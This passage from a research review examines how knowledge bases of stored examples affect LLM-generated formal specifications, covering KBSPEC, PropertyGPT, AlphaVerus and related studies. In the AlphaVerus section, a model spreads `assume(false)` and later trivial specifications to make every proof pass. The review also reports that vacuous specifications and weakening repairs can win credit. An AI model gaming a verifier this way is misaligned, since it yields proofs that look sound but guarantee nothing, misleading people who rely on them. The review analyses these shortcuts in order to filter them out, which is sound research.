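Removing duplicate passages also helped accuracy on Natural Questions keep rising as the store grew. A large random sample contains more duplicates than a small one, so without this step some of the added size is only repetition. A second property about the same function has the same effect.

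### Agents that store their own successes

Research on agents offers a closer parallel to a knowledge base of worked examples. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) gave an agent a few human-written examples and let it attempt a series of training tasks. They stored a record of each successful attempt. At each step of a new task, the agent retrieved the six or ten most similar records. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

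| Benchmark | Human examples only | After all training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in a text world | 73% | 89% |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries | 75% | 79% |
| Wordcraft, combining elements into new ones | 55% | 64% |

Performance improved least on InterCode-SQL, the only one of the three benchmarks that involves writing code. On all three, most of the improvement came in the first quarter of the training tasks. ALFWorld's success rate was already 84% after 100 tasks and rose only five percentage points over the remaining 3,400.

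These figures count tasks attempted, but the agent stored only its successes. If about four in five attempts succeeded, the ALFWorld store grew from 18 records to about 100 over the first 100 tasks, and to nearly 3,000 by the end. The first increase, about fivefold, then gave 11 points, and the second, almost thirtyfold, gave five. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the slowdown to each new record being retrieved less often once there are many others. The agent also had fewer failures left to fix, so the same improvement in its examples would have produced a smaller gain.

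Size alone did not determine the result. Five repetitions of the process, with the same tasks and procedure, produced knowledge bases that differed noticeably in quality. Within a single run, adding records sometimes lowered the success rate. A record of a successful attempt can contain a bad decision, which an agent that retrieves the record may repeat.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, found a similar upward trend with U-Mem, a system that stores short lessons instead of complete records. As the number of source tasks increased from 0 to 1,000, the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 37.8% to 52.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. However, when the model failed a task, U-Mem obtained the correct solution from a stronger model, so a larger store also contained more of the stronger model's knowledge. The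 paper lists 2,000 training tasks for HotpotQA in its main experiment but reports the same accuracy, so either the second thousand tasks did not improve accuracy or the two descriptions refer to the same run.

They also measured how similar the average test task in each benchmark was to its nearest training task, the quantity that the nearest-neighbour calculation predicts. Benchmarks with closer matches gained more from U-Mem ($r = 0.89$). But this is weak evidence that closeness caused the gains, because the main experiments cover only four benchmarks, which also differ in subject and difficulty.

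### When more entries crowd out useful ones

The prompt has room for only a few examples, and a larger store can fill it with near-copies. Suppose a system retrieves three examples for a new `transfer` function that charges a fee. The store contains two ordinary `transfer` functions and one that charges a fee, so the prompt includes all three. Someone then adds five more ordinary `transfer` functions, and the retriever ranks them slightly above the one with the fee. The prompt now contains three versions of the same rule and no example of how to specify a fee, even though the best match is at least as similar to the new function as before.

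*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (January 2026), an agent study, reports a case of this. The success rate rose from 44.4% with an empty memory to 46.8% with 20 stored experiences, fell to 43.2% with 30, and returned to 46.8% as the memory grew to 50. The retrieval logs showed that a group of very similar tasks entered the memory between 20 and 30. The narrow rules from these tasks took both available places and displaced more general ones. Later experiences were more varied, and the problem went away. The changes are small enough that chance may have played a part, but the logs make crowding a plausible explanation.

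Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) examined the effect more systematically in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*. They had a language model turn past attempts at mathematics problems, online shopping and software repairs into short lessons. To make smaller stores, they grouped similar lessons and kept the most central one in each group. As the store grew, the retrieved lessons became steadily more similar to the new task. But performance was best at an intermediate size, because very small stores had lost essential lessons and the full one contained too many that overlapped.

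Grouping removes repetition first, so the intermediate stores were more varied than random samples of the same size would have been. The result therefore does not show that deleting entries at random would help. It does show that a rise in similarity is not enough to establish that a larger store is better. A specification study that reported only the similarity of the retrieved code would not reveal the decline.

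Wu and colleagues found a related loss when they switched off the steps in U-Mem that merge and delete overlapping lessons. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 3.2 points to 49.2%, still well above the 37.8% without memory.

### KBSPEC with and without a size limit

Among specification systems, KBSPEC provides the closest comparison. Wang and Sun ran it on the same 699 Java programs with its usual limit of 300 entries, without the filter that enforces the limit, and with only the 83 documents and guidelines it starts from. C@All, the average completeness with failed programs counted as zero, is the most informative column:

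| Model | Knowledge base | Entries | Pass rate | C@Pass | C@All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Starting documents | 83 | 56.9% | 58.5% | 33.3% |
| | Filtered | limit of 300 | 74.0% | 52.1% | 38.5% |
| | Unfiltered | 1,385 | 74.5% | 46.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Starting documents | 83 | 17.2% | 78.9% | 13.5% |
| | Filtered | limit of 300 | 47.4% | 65.3% | 30.9% |
| | Unfiltered | 1,669 | 52.5% | 57.4% | 30.1% |
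| Claude Sonnet 5 | Starting documents | 83 | 27.8% | 82.0% | 22.8% |
| | Filtered | limit of 300 | 62.7% | 63.0% | 39.5% |
| | Unfiltered | 814 | 61.1% | 62.9% | 38.5% |

With all three models, C@All rises from the smallest knowledge base to the filtered one and then falls. The large rise can't be attributed to size alone, because the 83 starting documents are general guidance, while most of the later entries come from practice on variants of the test programs. KBSPEC would probably have improved even at the same size if Wang and Sun had replaced the starting documents with 83 of the entries from practice.

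When the unfiltered knowledge base replaced the filtered one, the pass rate hardly changed for GPT-5.2, rose by five percentage points for GPT-5-mini and fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 5. C@All fell by 3.6, 0.8 and 1.0 points respectively. Wang and Sun mention three repeated runs but don't report the spread between them, so the two smaller drops could be chance.

For GPT-5-mini, the larger knowledge base raised the number of passing programs from 331 to 367. One might suppose that the 36 additional programs simply had weak specifications, which lowered the average and left everything else as it was. The totals rule this out. Multiplying the number of passing programs by their average completeness gives

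$$331 \times 0.653 \approx 216 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 367 \times 0.574 \approx 211$$

Adding programs could only have increased the first total, so for it to fall, some programs that passed with the filtered knowledge base must have received weaker specifications or stopped passing. For GPT-5.2 the total fell further, from 269 to 244, even though four more programs passed. Judged by pass rate alone, the larger knowledge base would have looked better for both models.

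Even so, the comparison cannot show that the larger size caused the worse result. The filter removes entries according to how often they helped or harmed during practice, so the unfiltered knowledge base was larger and also contained entries that the filter would have removed as unhelpful. KBSPEC also retrieves from its knowledge base during practice, so the two versions probably collected different entries from the second round onward. A test of size alone would compare the filtered knowledge base with random samples of it, or the unfiltered one with random samples of 300 of its entries.

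Closer matches probably helped little here. For GPT-5.2, the unfiltered knowledge base was at most 4.6 times as large as the filtered one. With $d = 10$, that would shorten the distance to the nearest entry by only 14%, and unhelpful entries among the three that KBSPEC shows could easily outweigh that gain.

The content of the knowledge base also mattered at the same limit. When Wang and Sun kept the filter but started KBSPEC with an empty knowledge base, C@All was 1.3 to 3.9 points lower than with the 83 starting entries. For GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 5, leaving out those entries did more harm than keeping hundreds of entries the filter would have removed.

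### What PropertyGPT's counts imply

Liu and colleagues varied how many top-ranked properties PropertyGPT keeps and how often it repairs them, but not how many it stores. They used all 623 properties to look for known vulnerabilities and a smaller set for the test on 90 expert properties. The two tests used different code and measures of success, so comparing their results can't show the effect of the knowledge base's size.

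The published counts still allow a rough estimate. Each PropertyGPT candidate depends on a single stored property, so deleting that property removes the candidate and leaves the others unchanged. Before the ranking step, a larger knowledge base therefore cannot lower recall, except through random variation in the model's answers. It can, however, lower precision by adding wrong candidates. Crowding can begin only when PropertyGPT cuts the list, but it can happen from the start in KBSPEC and SpecAgent because they show the model at most three examples.

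Suppose someone deletes half of the stored properties at random. If $m$ candidates match an expert property, and each came from a different stored property, the chance that at least one remains is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

In the OUSD project, 67 candidates matched ten expert properties, or nearly seven each, so PropertyGPT would almost certainly still find all ten. In Radicle Drips, nine candidates matched seven expert properties, and it would lose about three of the seven. Spreading the matches as evenly as possible within each of the nine projects and adding up the results gives the following:

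| Share of the knowledge base kept | Expert properties found, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| All (measured) | 71 (79%) |
| Half (estimated) | about 57 (64%) |
| A quarter (estimated) | about 39 (44%) |

On this estimate, going from a quarter of the knowledge base to half adds about 18 properties, and going from half to the whole adds 14. The true losses from using a smaller knowledge base could be larger, because an uneven spread of candidates leaves more expert properties dependent on a single one. They could also be smaller, if good candidates that the ranking had discarded would replace the lost ones. If Liu and colleagues have a record of which stored property each candidate came from, they could measure the losses without running the language model again.

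The estimate is for shrinking the knowledge base, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of growing it beyond 623 properties. PropertyGPT missed 19 of the 90 expert properties, so additional entries could recover at most 19 in this test. Nine of those belong to OpenZeppelin, where more properties from ordinary projects would probably help little.

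## Which examples are worth keeping and showing?

A stored example can be good in four separate ways. Its specification may be correct, meaning that the verifier accepts it for the code it came with. It may be strong enough to rule out faulty versions of that code. It may fit the new code, and it may in fact help the model. Each quality needs its own test:

| Quality | How to test it | An example that lacks it |
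|---|---|---|
| Correct | Run the verifier on the stored code | A `transfer` rule under which both balances always change, which is false if the two accounts are the same |
| Strong | Count the mutants it rejects | A `transfer` rule that only forbids the recipient's balance to fall |
| Fits the new code | Compare it with the specification that the new code needs | The rule for an ordinary transfer, shown for a token that charges a fee |
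| Helps the model | Run the model with and without it | An official example with a construct that the verifier doesn't fully support |

The last row comes from a case that Wang and Sun describe. The Java method `bigDiff` subtracts the smallest element of an array from the largest. The retriever finds sound and relevant official JML examples about computing a maximum. But they lead the model to write `\max` and `\min`, which the verifier, OpenJML, supports only in part, so verification fails. A record of an earlier repair helps more, because it shows how to avoid `\max` by using `\forall` to make a statement about every element.

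Correctness is the easiest quality to test, but a filter that kept only verified entries could remove useful ones, such as the violated properties in PropertyGPT's collection. A verified specification may also be too weak to be useful. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a programming task, Cowbell Packing, whose postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns zero satisfies it.

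### How KBSPEC decides what to keep

KBSPEC tests directly whether each entry helps, by running the model with and without it. It starts from 83 items: 31 tutorial pages, 26 exercises, 11 worked examples and 15 guidelines for repairing common errors. A language model adds a short summary and some keywords to each item, and the retrieval key is a single embedding of the item, summary and keywords.

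For each of the 100 programs in a practice round, KBSPEC does the following:

1. It has the model write a specification without any stored entry, as a baseline.
2. It retrieves the five closest entries and has the model write five more specifications, each with one entry in the prompt.
3. It compares each result with the baseline. An entry counts as helpful if the specification passes where the baseline failed, as harmful if it fails where the baseline passed, and otherwise as neutral.
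4. It tries to repair each failed specification up to three times, again with one entry per attempt, and compares the outcome with repairs made without entries.

Each trial puts only one entry in the prompt, so a success or failure can be attributed to that entry. If the prompt held three, it would be unclear which of them had made the difference.

Many repairs fix part of the problem, so KBSPEC also gives partial credit when the repairs fail both with and without the entry. Suppose the verifier reports two overflow errors and a faulty loop invariant, and after the repair it reports one overflow error and an unproved postcondition. Two of the three original errors are gone, so the entry receives 2/3 of a helpful mark and 1/3 of a neutral one. The new error doesn't count against the entry, because fixing the earlier ones may have let the verifier reach a deeper problem. If an error fixed in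 an earlier attempt comes back, the entry in use at that point receives part of a harmful mark.

At the end of the round, KBSPEC ranks the entries by

$$r = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{harmful}}{\text{helpful} + \text{harmful} + \text{neutral}}$$

and keeps the best 300. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Here are four entries with invented counts:

| Entry | Helpful | Harmful | Neutral | $r$ |
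|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used 20 times, often with success | 6 | 1 | 13 | 0.25 |
| Used once, with success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Never retrieved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Used ten times, with mixed results | 2 | 3 | 5 | −0.10 |

For the first entry, $r = (6-1)/20 = 0.25$. The entry with a single success ranks far above it, although it has much less evidence in its favour. This matters because the counts restart at zero in every round. A round has 500 first attempts and at most 1,500 repairs, or roughly two to seven trials per entry if they are spread evenly over 300 entries.

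With so few trials, luck can decide which entries are kept. Suppose a model's specification for some program passes 30% of the time whatever the prompt contains. In each trial, a useless entry then has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of seeming to help, because the specification passes with it and fails without it, and an equal chance of seeming to hurt. These results would cancel out over many trials, but they often won't over two or three.

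After the filter has run, KBSPEC adds the round's successful specifications and repairs as new entries, unless they nearly duplicate an existing one. By this description, entries from the last round are used on the test programs without having been tried first. At test time, the prompt contains the three entries most similar to the new code. Helpfulness scores affect only which entries KBSPEC keeps. An entry that helped on its own may also add nothing when shown with two others that show the same thing.

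### What KBSPEC gains

Wang and Sun compare KBSPEC with simpler ways of prompting the same models. Few-shot prompting shows two fixed, expert-written examples. Guided repair adds feedback from the verifier and advice for each type of error. SpecGen holds a conversation with the model over several turns and alters failed specifications by fixed rules. Each cell gives the pass rate, C@Pass (average completeness among passing programs) and C@All (average completeness with failures counted as zero), in percent:

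| Method | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 10.7 / 85.7 / 9.2 | 5.6 / 89.1 / 5.0 | 5.7 / 94.3 / 5.4 |
| Few-shot | 14.9 / 87.7 / 13.0 | 7.6 / 92.6 / 7.0 | 20.9 / 79.2 / 16.6 |
| Guided repair | 30.9 / 78.9 / 24.4 | 18.3 / 81.5 / 14.9 | 27.2 / 80.9 / 22.0 |
| SpecGen | 41.6 / 64.0 / 26.7 | 28.2 / 74.1 / 20.9 | 47.9 / 64.2 / 30.8 |
| KBSPEC | 74.0 / 52.1 / 38.5 | 47.4 / 65.3 / 30.9 | 62.7 / 63.0 / 39.5 |

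KBSPEC has the highest C@All with every model, 9 to 12 points above SpecGen, but an unknown part of this lead comes from practising on variants of the test programs. Few-shot prompting is a weak baseline because it gets only one attempt. Guided repair is a better baseline, and KBSPEC still scores 14 to 18 points higher.

Switching off one part at a time shows where the gain comes from. The figures are C@All:

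| Version | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38.5 | 30.9 | 39.5 |
| No documentation at the start | 36.0 | 29.6 | 35.5 |
| Documentation only, no learned entries | 33.3 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| No partial credit | 37.0 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
| No repair at test time | 16.7 | 13.7 | 26.1 |

Learned entries matter much more for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 than for GPT-5.2, which does fairly well with documentation alone. Repair matters for all three. Without it, GPT-5.2's pass rate drops from 74% to 22%, so most of its specifications pass only after a correction.

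The documentation helps indirectly. It makes up 20% of GPT-5.2's final knowledge base but less than 2% of what is retrieved at test time, and the retriever never retrieves a tutorial page or a repair guideline for any model. Yet starting without documentation lowers C@All. In the first practice round, when there is nothing else to retrieve, the documents seem to help the model produce the successes that KBSPEC then stores.

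Which examples help also depends on the model. Of the repairs stored for GPT-5-mini, 22% fix misplaced annotations, compared with 1% for GPT-5.2, which rarely makes that mistake.

### Do weak examples teach weakness?

In the main table, completeness among passing programs fell from 86% for plain GPT-5.2 to 52% with KBSPEC. The stored repairs are a likely cause, since between a third and a half of them relaxed a postcondition. KBSPEC's credit rule also depends only on whether a specification passes, so an entry that makes the proof pass by dropping the postcondition gets the same full credit as one that adds a missing bound to prevent overflow.

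A less troubling explanation is that harder programs may get weaker specifications. Plain GPT-5.2 passes on only 75 programs, probably easy ones, while KBSPEC passes on 517. For a method that counts certain elements of an array, for instance, the exact postcondition calls for the construct `\num_of`, which OpenJML doesn't fully support. A model that avoids it may specify only that the count lies between zero and the array's length.

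At most 75 of the 517 programs passed before. Even if all 75 now had a completeness of zero and the others matched the old average of 86%, the overall average would still be 73%. The newly passing programs must therefore have weaker specifications than the old ones did, which is true under both explanations.

The version with documentation alone is better evidence because it has no stored repairs to imitate. With it, GPT-5.2's average is already down to 58.5%, while the pass rate is up to 57%. Imitating weak learned entries therefore can't explain 27 of the 34 points lost. For GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 5, less than half of the fall happens at that stage (10 of 24 points and 12 of 31). The rest comes with the learned entries, but so does most of the rise in the two models' pass rates, and these figures don't separate the two causes.

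Claude Sonnet 5 also writes weaker specifications on the first attempt. With learned entries and no repair at test time, it passes on 39% of the programs with an average completeness of 67%, compared with 21% and 79% for few-shot prompting. The lower completeness must therefore come from the entries or the harder programs, not from repair during the test.

Wang and Sun reply to the worry with the full distribution. These are the numbers of passing programs at each level of completeness:

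| Completeness | GPT-5.2: SpecGen | GPT-5.2: KBSPEC | GPT-5-mini: SpecGen | GPT-5-mini: KBSPEC | Claude Sonnet 5: SpecGen | Claude Sonnet 5: KBSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 50 | 148 | 23 | 39 | 55 | 54 |
| 25% to 50% | 35 | 100 | 16 | 70 | 42 | 94 |
| 50% to 75% | 49 | 92 | 26 | 57 | 52 | 98 |
| 75% or more | 157 | 177 | 132 | 165 | 186 | 192 |

KBSPEC produces more specifications in the top completeness band with every model, and the KBSPEC paper concludes that the method turns failures into passes without relying on trivial specifications. The table supports the claim about passes better than the claim about trivial specifications. With GPT-5.2, KBSPEC passes on 226 more programs than SpecGen, but 163 more specifications have a completeness below 50% and only 20 more are in the top band. With Claude Sonnet 5, six more are in the top band.

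The totals also don't show whether individual programs got worse. A program with a strong specification under SpecGen may have a weak one under KBSPEC while another program takes its place in the top band. Comparing completeness program by program would show this, as would rerunning KBSPEC after deleting the repairs that relaxed a postcondition.

Even that deletion would need some care, because Wang and Sun sorted the repairs by matching keywords, which can't distinguish repairs that weaken a rule needlessly from those that have to. For example, the rule that a transfer always changes both balances is false for transfers from an account to itself, so the right repair is to relax the rule for that case.

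### Filtering for strength

An experiment in *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) shows the danger of storing unchecked successes most clearly. The system translates Dafny programs into Verus, the verification language for Rust, and stores each translation that passes. It picks stored translations at random for later prompts, so a bad one can turn up in the prompt for any program.

When the system ran on 100 programs with its filters switched off, only one translation at first contained the statement `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept a contradiction as true, so anything can be proved. Soon the model was adding it to every program. After that statement was banned, other shortcuts replaced it, including trivial specifications and a setting that permits infinite loops.

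The complete system has three filters. A text search looks for known tricks such as `assume(false)`, and a language model compares each translation with the original program. The third filter, the most relevant to weak specifications, prompts a model to write a trivial program that meets the specification, such as one that returns an empty array. If the verifier accepts that program, the system discards the translation.

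This test would catch the weak `transfer` rule, because a function that does nothing satisfies it. It would also catch the Dafny specification for the common elements of two arrays, which always accepts an empty list. It would miss a specification that rules out every trivial program but allows a subtle bug, so mutants are still needed to detect such specifications.

Systems that train a model on verifier feedback have the same problem. According to *SpecRL* (2026), a vacuous specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one that fails, so the model may learn to prefer vacuous specifications. SpecRL therefore gives no reward for postconditions such as `true`. KBSPEC could similarly credit an entry only when the specification verifies and completeness also rises.

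How much an example helps depends on the model, but the filtered collection also helped models that weren't used to make it. Aggarwal and colleagues took translations produced by Llama 3.1 70B and gave them as examples to GPT-4o, which had to write code and proofs for 85 given specifications. It solved 38% of them, compared with 27% when given only a few standard examples. For a smaller model, Qwen-32B, the rate rose from 14% to 27%.

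### Useful and similar are different things

The most direct comparison of usefulness with similarity comes from robotics. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that controls a simulated robot arm in tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. At every step, the system searches recorded demonstrations of the task for the four frames most like the current camera view and adds them to the model's input.

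Each task had 20 demonstrations, from which the researchers chose five. To measure usefulness, they drew 60 random sets of five and ran the robot ten times with each. A regression then estimated how much each demonstration added to the success rate, much as one could rate footballers from the results of randomly mixed teams. The test used 40 new starting positions for each of 19 tasks:

| How the five demonstrations were chosen | Success rate |
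|---|---|
| Highest measured usefulness | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the starting scene | 55.7% |
| At random | 55.5% |
| Lowest measured usefulness | 43.8% |

Similarity did no better than chance. On one task, the demonstration that looked most similar ranked 19th out of 20 for usefulness.

Similarity may still help find examples of the right task, since all 20 demonstrations already belonged to it. When the researchers swapped in demonstrations of a different task, success on 12 tasks fell from 88% to 2%. They also mixed demonstrations from two tasks. If the tasks had different scenes, the five most similar demonstrations all belonged to the right task. If the tasks shared a scene and differed only in their goal, the share from the right task was no better than chance. Code retrieval has a similar limit, since embeddings can find `transfer` functions but can't distinguish a fee from a mistake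 when a sum is missing.

The advantage of choosing by usefulness also depended on how many demonstrations the robot could use. On seven of the tasks, the advantage was 13 points with three demonstrations and 12 with five, but less than one point with ten. Ten demonstrations are half the pool and inevitably include many middling ones, so the choice matters less. Using only the five most useful demonstrations did seven points better than using all 20.

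Measuring usefulness took 600 runs per task, although trying ten random sets for ten runs each and keeping the best gave two thirds of the gain. The individual ratings were unreliable, since ratings based on half of the starting positions hardly agreed with those based on the other half (a rank correlation of 0.14). The ratings therefore worked for choosing sets of demonstrations but not for judging single ones. KBSPEC has even less data on each entry, with only a handful of trials.

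A specification system also can't copy the method directly, because Li and colleagues tested demonstrations on the same task the robot would face later, whereas a new function usually needs its specification only once. KBSPEC's scores are averages over many different programs, so they can show which entries help in general but not which one is best for a particular function. The robot study also covers only one version of one control model, because three other versions either did not use the demonstrations or failed the tasks altogether.

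Work on code suggests that an example is also more useful when its answer resembles the one the new code needs. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?*, had Codex write comments for Java methods. On one collection, choosing examples with similar code gave a BLEU score of 37.0, and choosing examples whose comments resembled the correct comment gave 43.2. The second method needs the correct answer in advance, so it only gives an upper bound. But a draft answer can be used instead, as in the Dafny study's second round of retrieval.

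### How many examples to show

More examples raise the chance that at least one is useful, but also the chance that one is misleading. Suppose each example has a 50% chance of being useful and a 10% chance of being misleading, independently of the others:

| Examples shown | At least one useful | At least one misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 61% |

Showing more than three or four examples can add little benefit, while the risk keeps rising. In practice, each added example is less likely to help than the one before, because it is less similar to the new code.

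Prompt length was a separate problem in early experiments. Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1 to 64. Codex could read about 8,000 tokens, which they divided equally between the examples and the new code, so with 64 examples each could have only about 123 tokens. In bug fixing, performance was best with 32 examples and fell sharply with 64. At 64, over 80% of the examples were cut short, and those lost 44% of their text. In generating short pieces of Python, where the examples fit, performance levelled off instead of falling. Four examples were enough to reach about 95% or more of the best score on all three tasks.

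*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Demonstration Retrievers in RAG* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that CodeLlama 13B did worse when its prompts contained more examples. One task was to write the assertion for a unit test, which states the expected result for one input, whereas a postcondition covers all inputs. The knowledge base had about 150,000 entries. With one example, up to 61% of the assertions matched the human-written ones exactly. With all six retrievers, that share fell steadily as the number of examples rose to nine. Cut-off examples can't explain the decline, because the prompts fitted within the length limit.

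He et al. suggest that examples with similar inputs but different outputs distract the model. In one of their cases, the model had to list the values in a Python dictionary whose keys begin with "EMP". It answered correctly with one or two examples. The third example returned a dictionary's keys instead of its values, and the model then returned the keys too. This is a concern for retrieving specifications by comparing code, since an ordinary `transfer` and one with a fee are also similar inputs that need different outputs.

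Too many examples can hurt results even when a model can read a million tokens. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) had three of Google's Gemini models translate programs between six languages, with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 examples. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of translations that compiled rose from 57% without examples to 62% with 25, and then declined. With 625 examples, some of the models were back near their starting level. A translation with Gemini 2.0 Flash also cost 21 times as much with 625 examples as with 25. The first examples mainly reduced compilation errors. With very long prompts, more programs compiled but then crashed or gave wrong results.

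Oskooei and colleagues chose the examples at random, so the decline may be due more to irrelevant material than to length. They expect a smaller decline with well-chosen examples.

No single number of examples works everywhere. In *AdapShot* (2026), which covers general language tasks, Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% of one set of science questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512, but the best number varied widely with the model and the task. *CL4SE* (2026) tested one to five examples in code generation and found no clear optimum on hard problems. The specification systems described so far show one to five examples, and none seems to have been tested by changing only this number. The results from other tasks make that range a reasonable default, particularly for a knowledge base full of near-copies.

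### When retrieved code does harm

A system can also do worse with retrieval than without it. Seddik, Seddik and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs*, tested five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The knowledge base came from 143,000 programming questions with answers. The figures are the average shares of problems solved on the first attempt:

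| What the prompt contains | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved code | 49.0% | 45.4% |
| A whole question and answer, found by BM25 | 34.8% | 35.2% |
| A whole question and answer, found by embedding | 50.0% | 32.2% |
| A function, found by embedding | 52.8% | 41.8% |
| A block within a function, found by embedding | 55.0% | 48.2% |

Retrieving whole entries by shared words lowered scores by 14 points on HumanEval and 10 on MBPP. Smaller pieces did better, probably because they contain less irrelevant material. But even blocks lowered the MBPP score of one of the models, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, from 56% to 47%.

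Retrieved code does more harm on some problems than the average suggests. *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) separates out problems where the retrieved code makes the correct answer less likely. On these problems, adding the code to the prompt lowered CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to the reference program, from 18.1 to 14.4. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) also found that irrelevant code can act as noise, and proposes retrieving code only when it is likely to help.

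A poorly matched example may change what a specification is about, as well as its quality. In *When More Retrieval Hurts* (2025), a model writes review comments on code changes. Without an example, it tends to describe what the code does. A retrieved review leads it to write a criticism instead and affects which issue it raises. A model writing a specification may likewise write about balances because the retrieved example does, even when the risk lies in who can call the function.

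A system can try several examples and compare the results instead of predicting which example will help. Seddik and colleagues generated one program without retrieval and one with each retrieval method, dropped those that crashed, and kept the one whose embedding was closest to the question's. This raised the averages to 59.8% and 60.6%, higher than with any single method. Always picking a correct program when there was one would have raised them to 69.8% and 63.0%.

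Specifications offer a better basis for that choice than similarity. A system could write one specification with each example and one with none, discard those that the verifier rejects and, of the rest, keep the one that rejects the most mutants. This works only if the code is known to be correct, because on buggy code it would discard the specification that exposes the bug.

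## Does the benefit carry over to unseen code?

A model can learn two things from old specifications. One is how to write for a particular verifier: its notation, the constructs it can't handle, and the numeric bounds it needs to complete a proof. This helps with almost any program in the same language. The other is what a certain kind of code should do. The rule that nobody can spend tokens they don't own, for example, helps only with code that handles tokens. A system can therefore do well on unseen programs without having carried over any rule about what they should do.

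### PropertyGPT on known flaws and past attacks

After the test on 90 expert properties, Liu and colleagues put all 623 properties into PropertyGPT's knowledge base and ran the system on code from a different source. They used 13 entries from CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, and 24 projects that attackers had exploited. PropertyGPT found 9 of the 13 CVE flaws and the flaws behind 17 of the 24 attacks.

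The catalogue then listed 577 flaws in smart contracts, of which 477 were integer overflows, where a number grows past the largest value its variable can hold. Liu and colleagues drew a more varied sample and ran four other tools on it for comparison:

| Type of flaw | In the sample | Found by PropertyGPT | Found by at least one other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access control | 4 | 3 | 2 |
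| Other logic errors | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsafe `delegatecall` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predictable random numbers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 13 | 9 | 8 |

PropertyGPT found nine bugs, including three that no other tool found. The best of the other tools, GPTScan+, found five. It also uses a language model but works from descriptions of bug patterns.

The attacked projects come from another team's benchmark of 60. Liu and colleagues dropped some because the code or the record of the attack was missing. They also dropped 11 reentrancy attacks, in which the attacker calls back into a contract before its first call has finished, because a standard lock prevents them. Another eight attacks, which used price manipulation, were left out because simple properties may not be able to catch them. These 19 exclusions are reasonable for a test of what the method was built for, but they mean that the detection rate of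 17 out of 24 (71%) doesn't apply to attacks in general. If PropertyGPT had missed all 19, the rate would be 17 out of 43 (40%).

The number of properties does not explain which attacks PropertyGPT caught. It wrote an average of 16 properties for the projects where it caught the attack and 15 for the others. It caught the Fortress Loan attack with only two properties but missed the BabySwap attack with 33. Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to missing context about how a contract is used once it is running. In the BGLD project, for example, the attacker abused a deflationary token, whose supply shrinks as people use it.

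The results for these 37 cases don't include false alarms. A reviewer who knows that a contract was robbed has good reason to keep looking for a flaw when a proof fails. Running the same properties on repaired versions of the contracts would measure the false-alarm rate.

Liu and colleagues also ran PropertyGPT on four live projects that pay rewards for bug reports. It produced 22 findings, and the developers confirmed and fixed 12 of them, paying $8,256 in rewards. These are the most convincing results on unseen code, because GPT-4 Turbo can't have read about flaws that nobody had reported.

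One of the confirmed bugs is in `withdrawForwardFee`, a function through which accounts called validators collect their fees. The function checks only that total withdrawals stay below total fees, so one validator can take the others' share. Let $T$ be the fees collected, $W$ the fees withdrawn so far and $a$ the amount of this withdrawal. Liu and colleagues print the postcondition that exposed the bug as

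$$T - W = W_{\text{old}} - W_{\text{old}} - a$$

The right-hand side is $-a$, so this condition would fail on correct code as well. The first term on the right should presumably be $T_{\text{old}}$, but the faulty function satisfies that corrected condition, because it leaves $T$ unchanged and raises $W$ by $a$. Neither version includes the missing rule that each validator may withdraw only their own share. If the printed condition is the one PropertyGPT wrote, the proof failed for an unrelated reason, and the person who examined the failure found the bug.

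### Similar scores for successes and failures

Liu and colleagues also tried to measure how well PropertyGPT generalises. For each of the 37 known cases, they scored the similarity between the tested code and the code PropertyGPT had retrieved. The score averages cosine similarity with a measure based on Word Mover's Distance, which reflects how far the words of one text lie from those of another in embedding space. The mean score was 0.68 for the 26 successes and 0.67 for the 11 failures.

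They conclude that PropertyGPT must have adapted its examples instead of copying them, because a score of 0.68 is neither very high nor very low. They also conclude that a lack of similar code can't have caused the failures, because the failures score almost the same as the successes.

The first conclusion is doubtful because we can't tell whether a similarity of 0.68 is moderate without knowing how similar two unrelated contracts would be. With the same embedding model, the earlier pair of sentences about a recession and tulips had a cosine similarity of 0.70. The retrieved code may therefore have been fairly close to the new code or hardly related to it.

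The second conclusion depends on a difference between two averages that is larger than it looks, because all 37 scores lie between 0.636 and 0.732. Before rounding, the averages are 0.684 and 0.672, a gap of about two thirds of the standard deviation within each group. PropertyGPT succeeded in 15 of the 19 cases that scored at least 0.68 and in 11 of the 18 that scored lower. That could be chance, but we would also expect it if closer examples did help.

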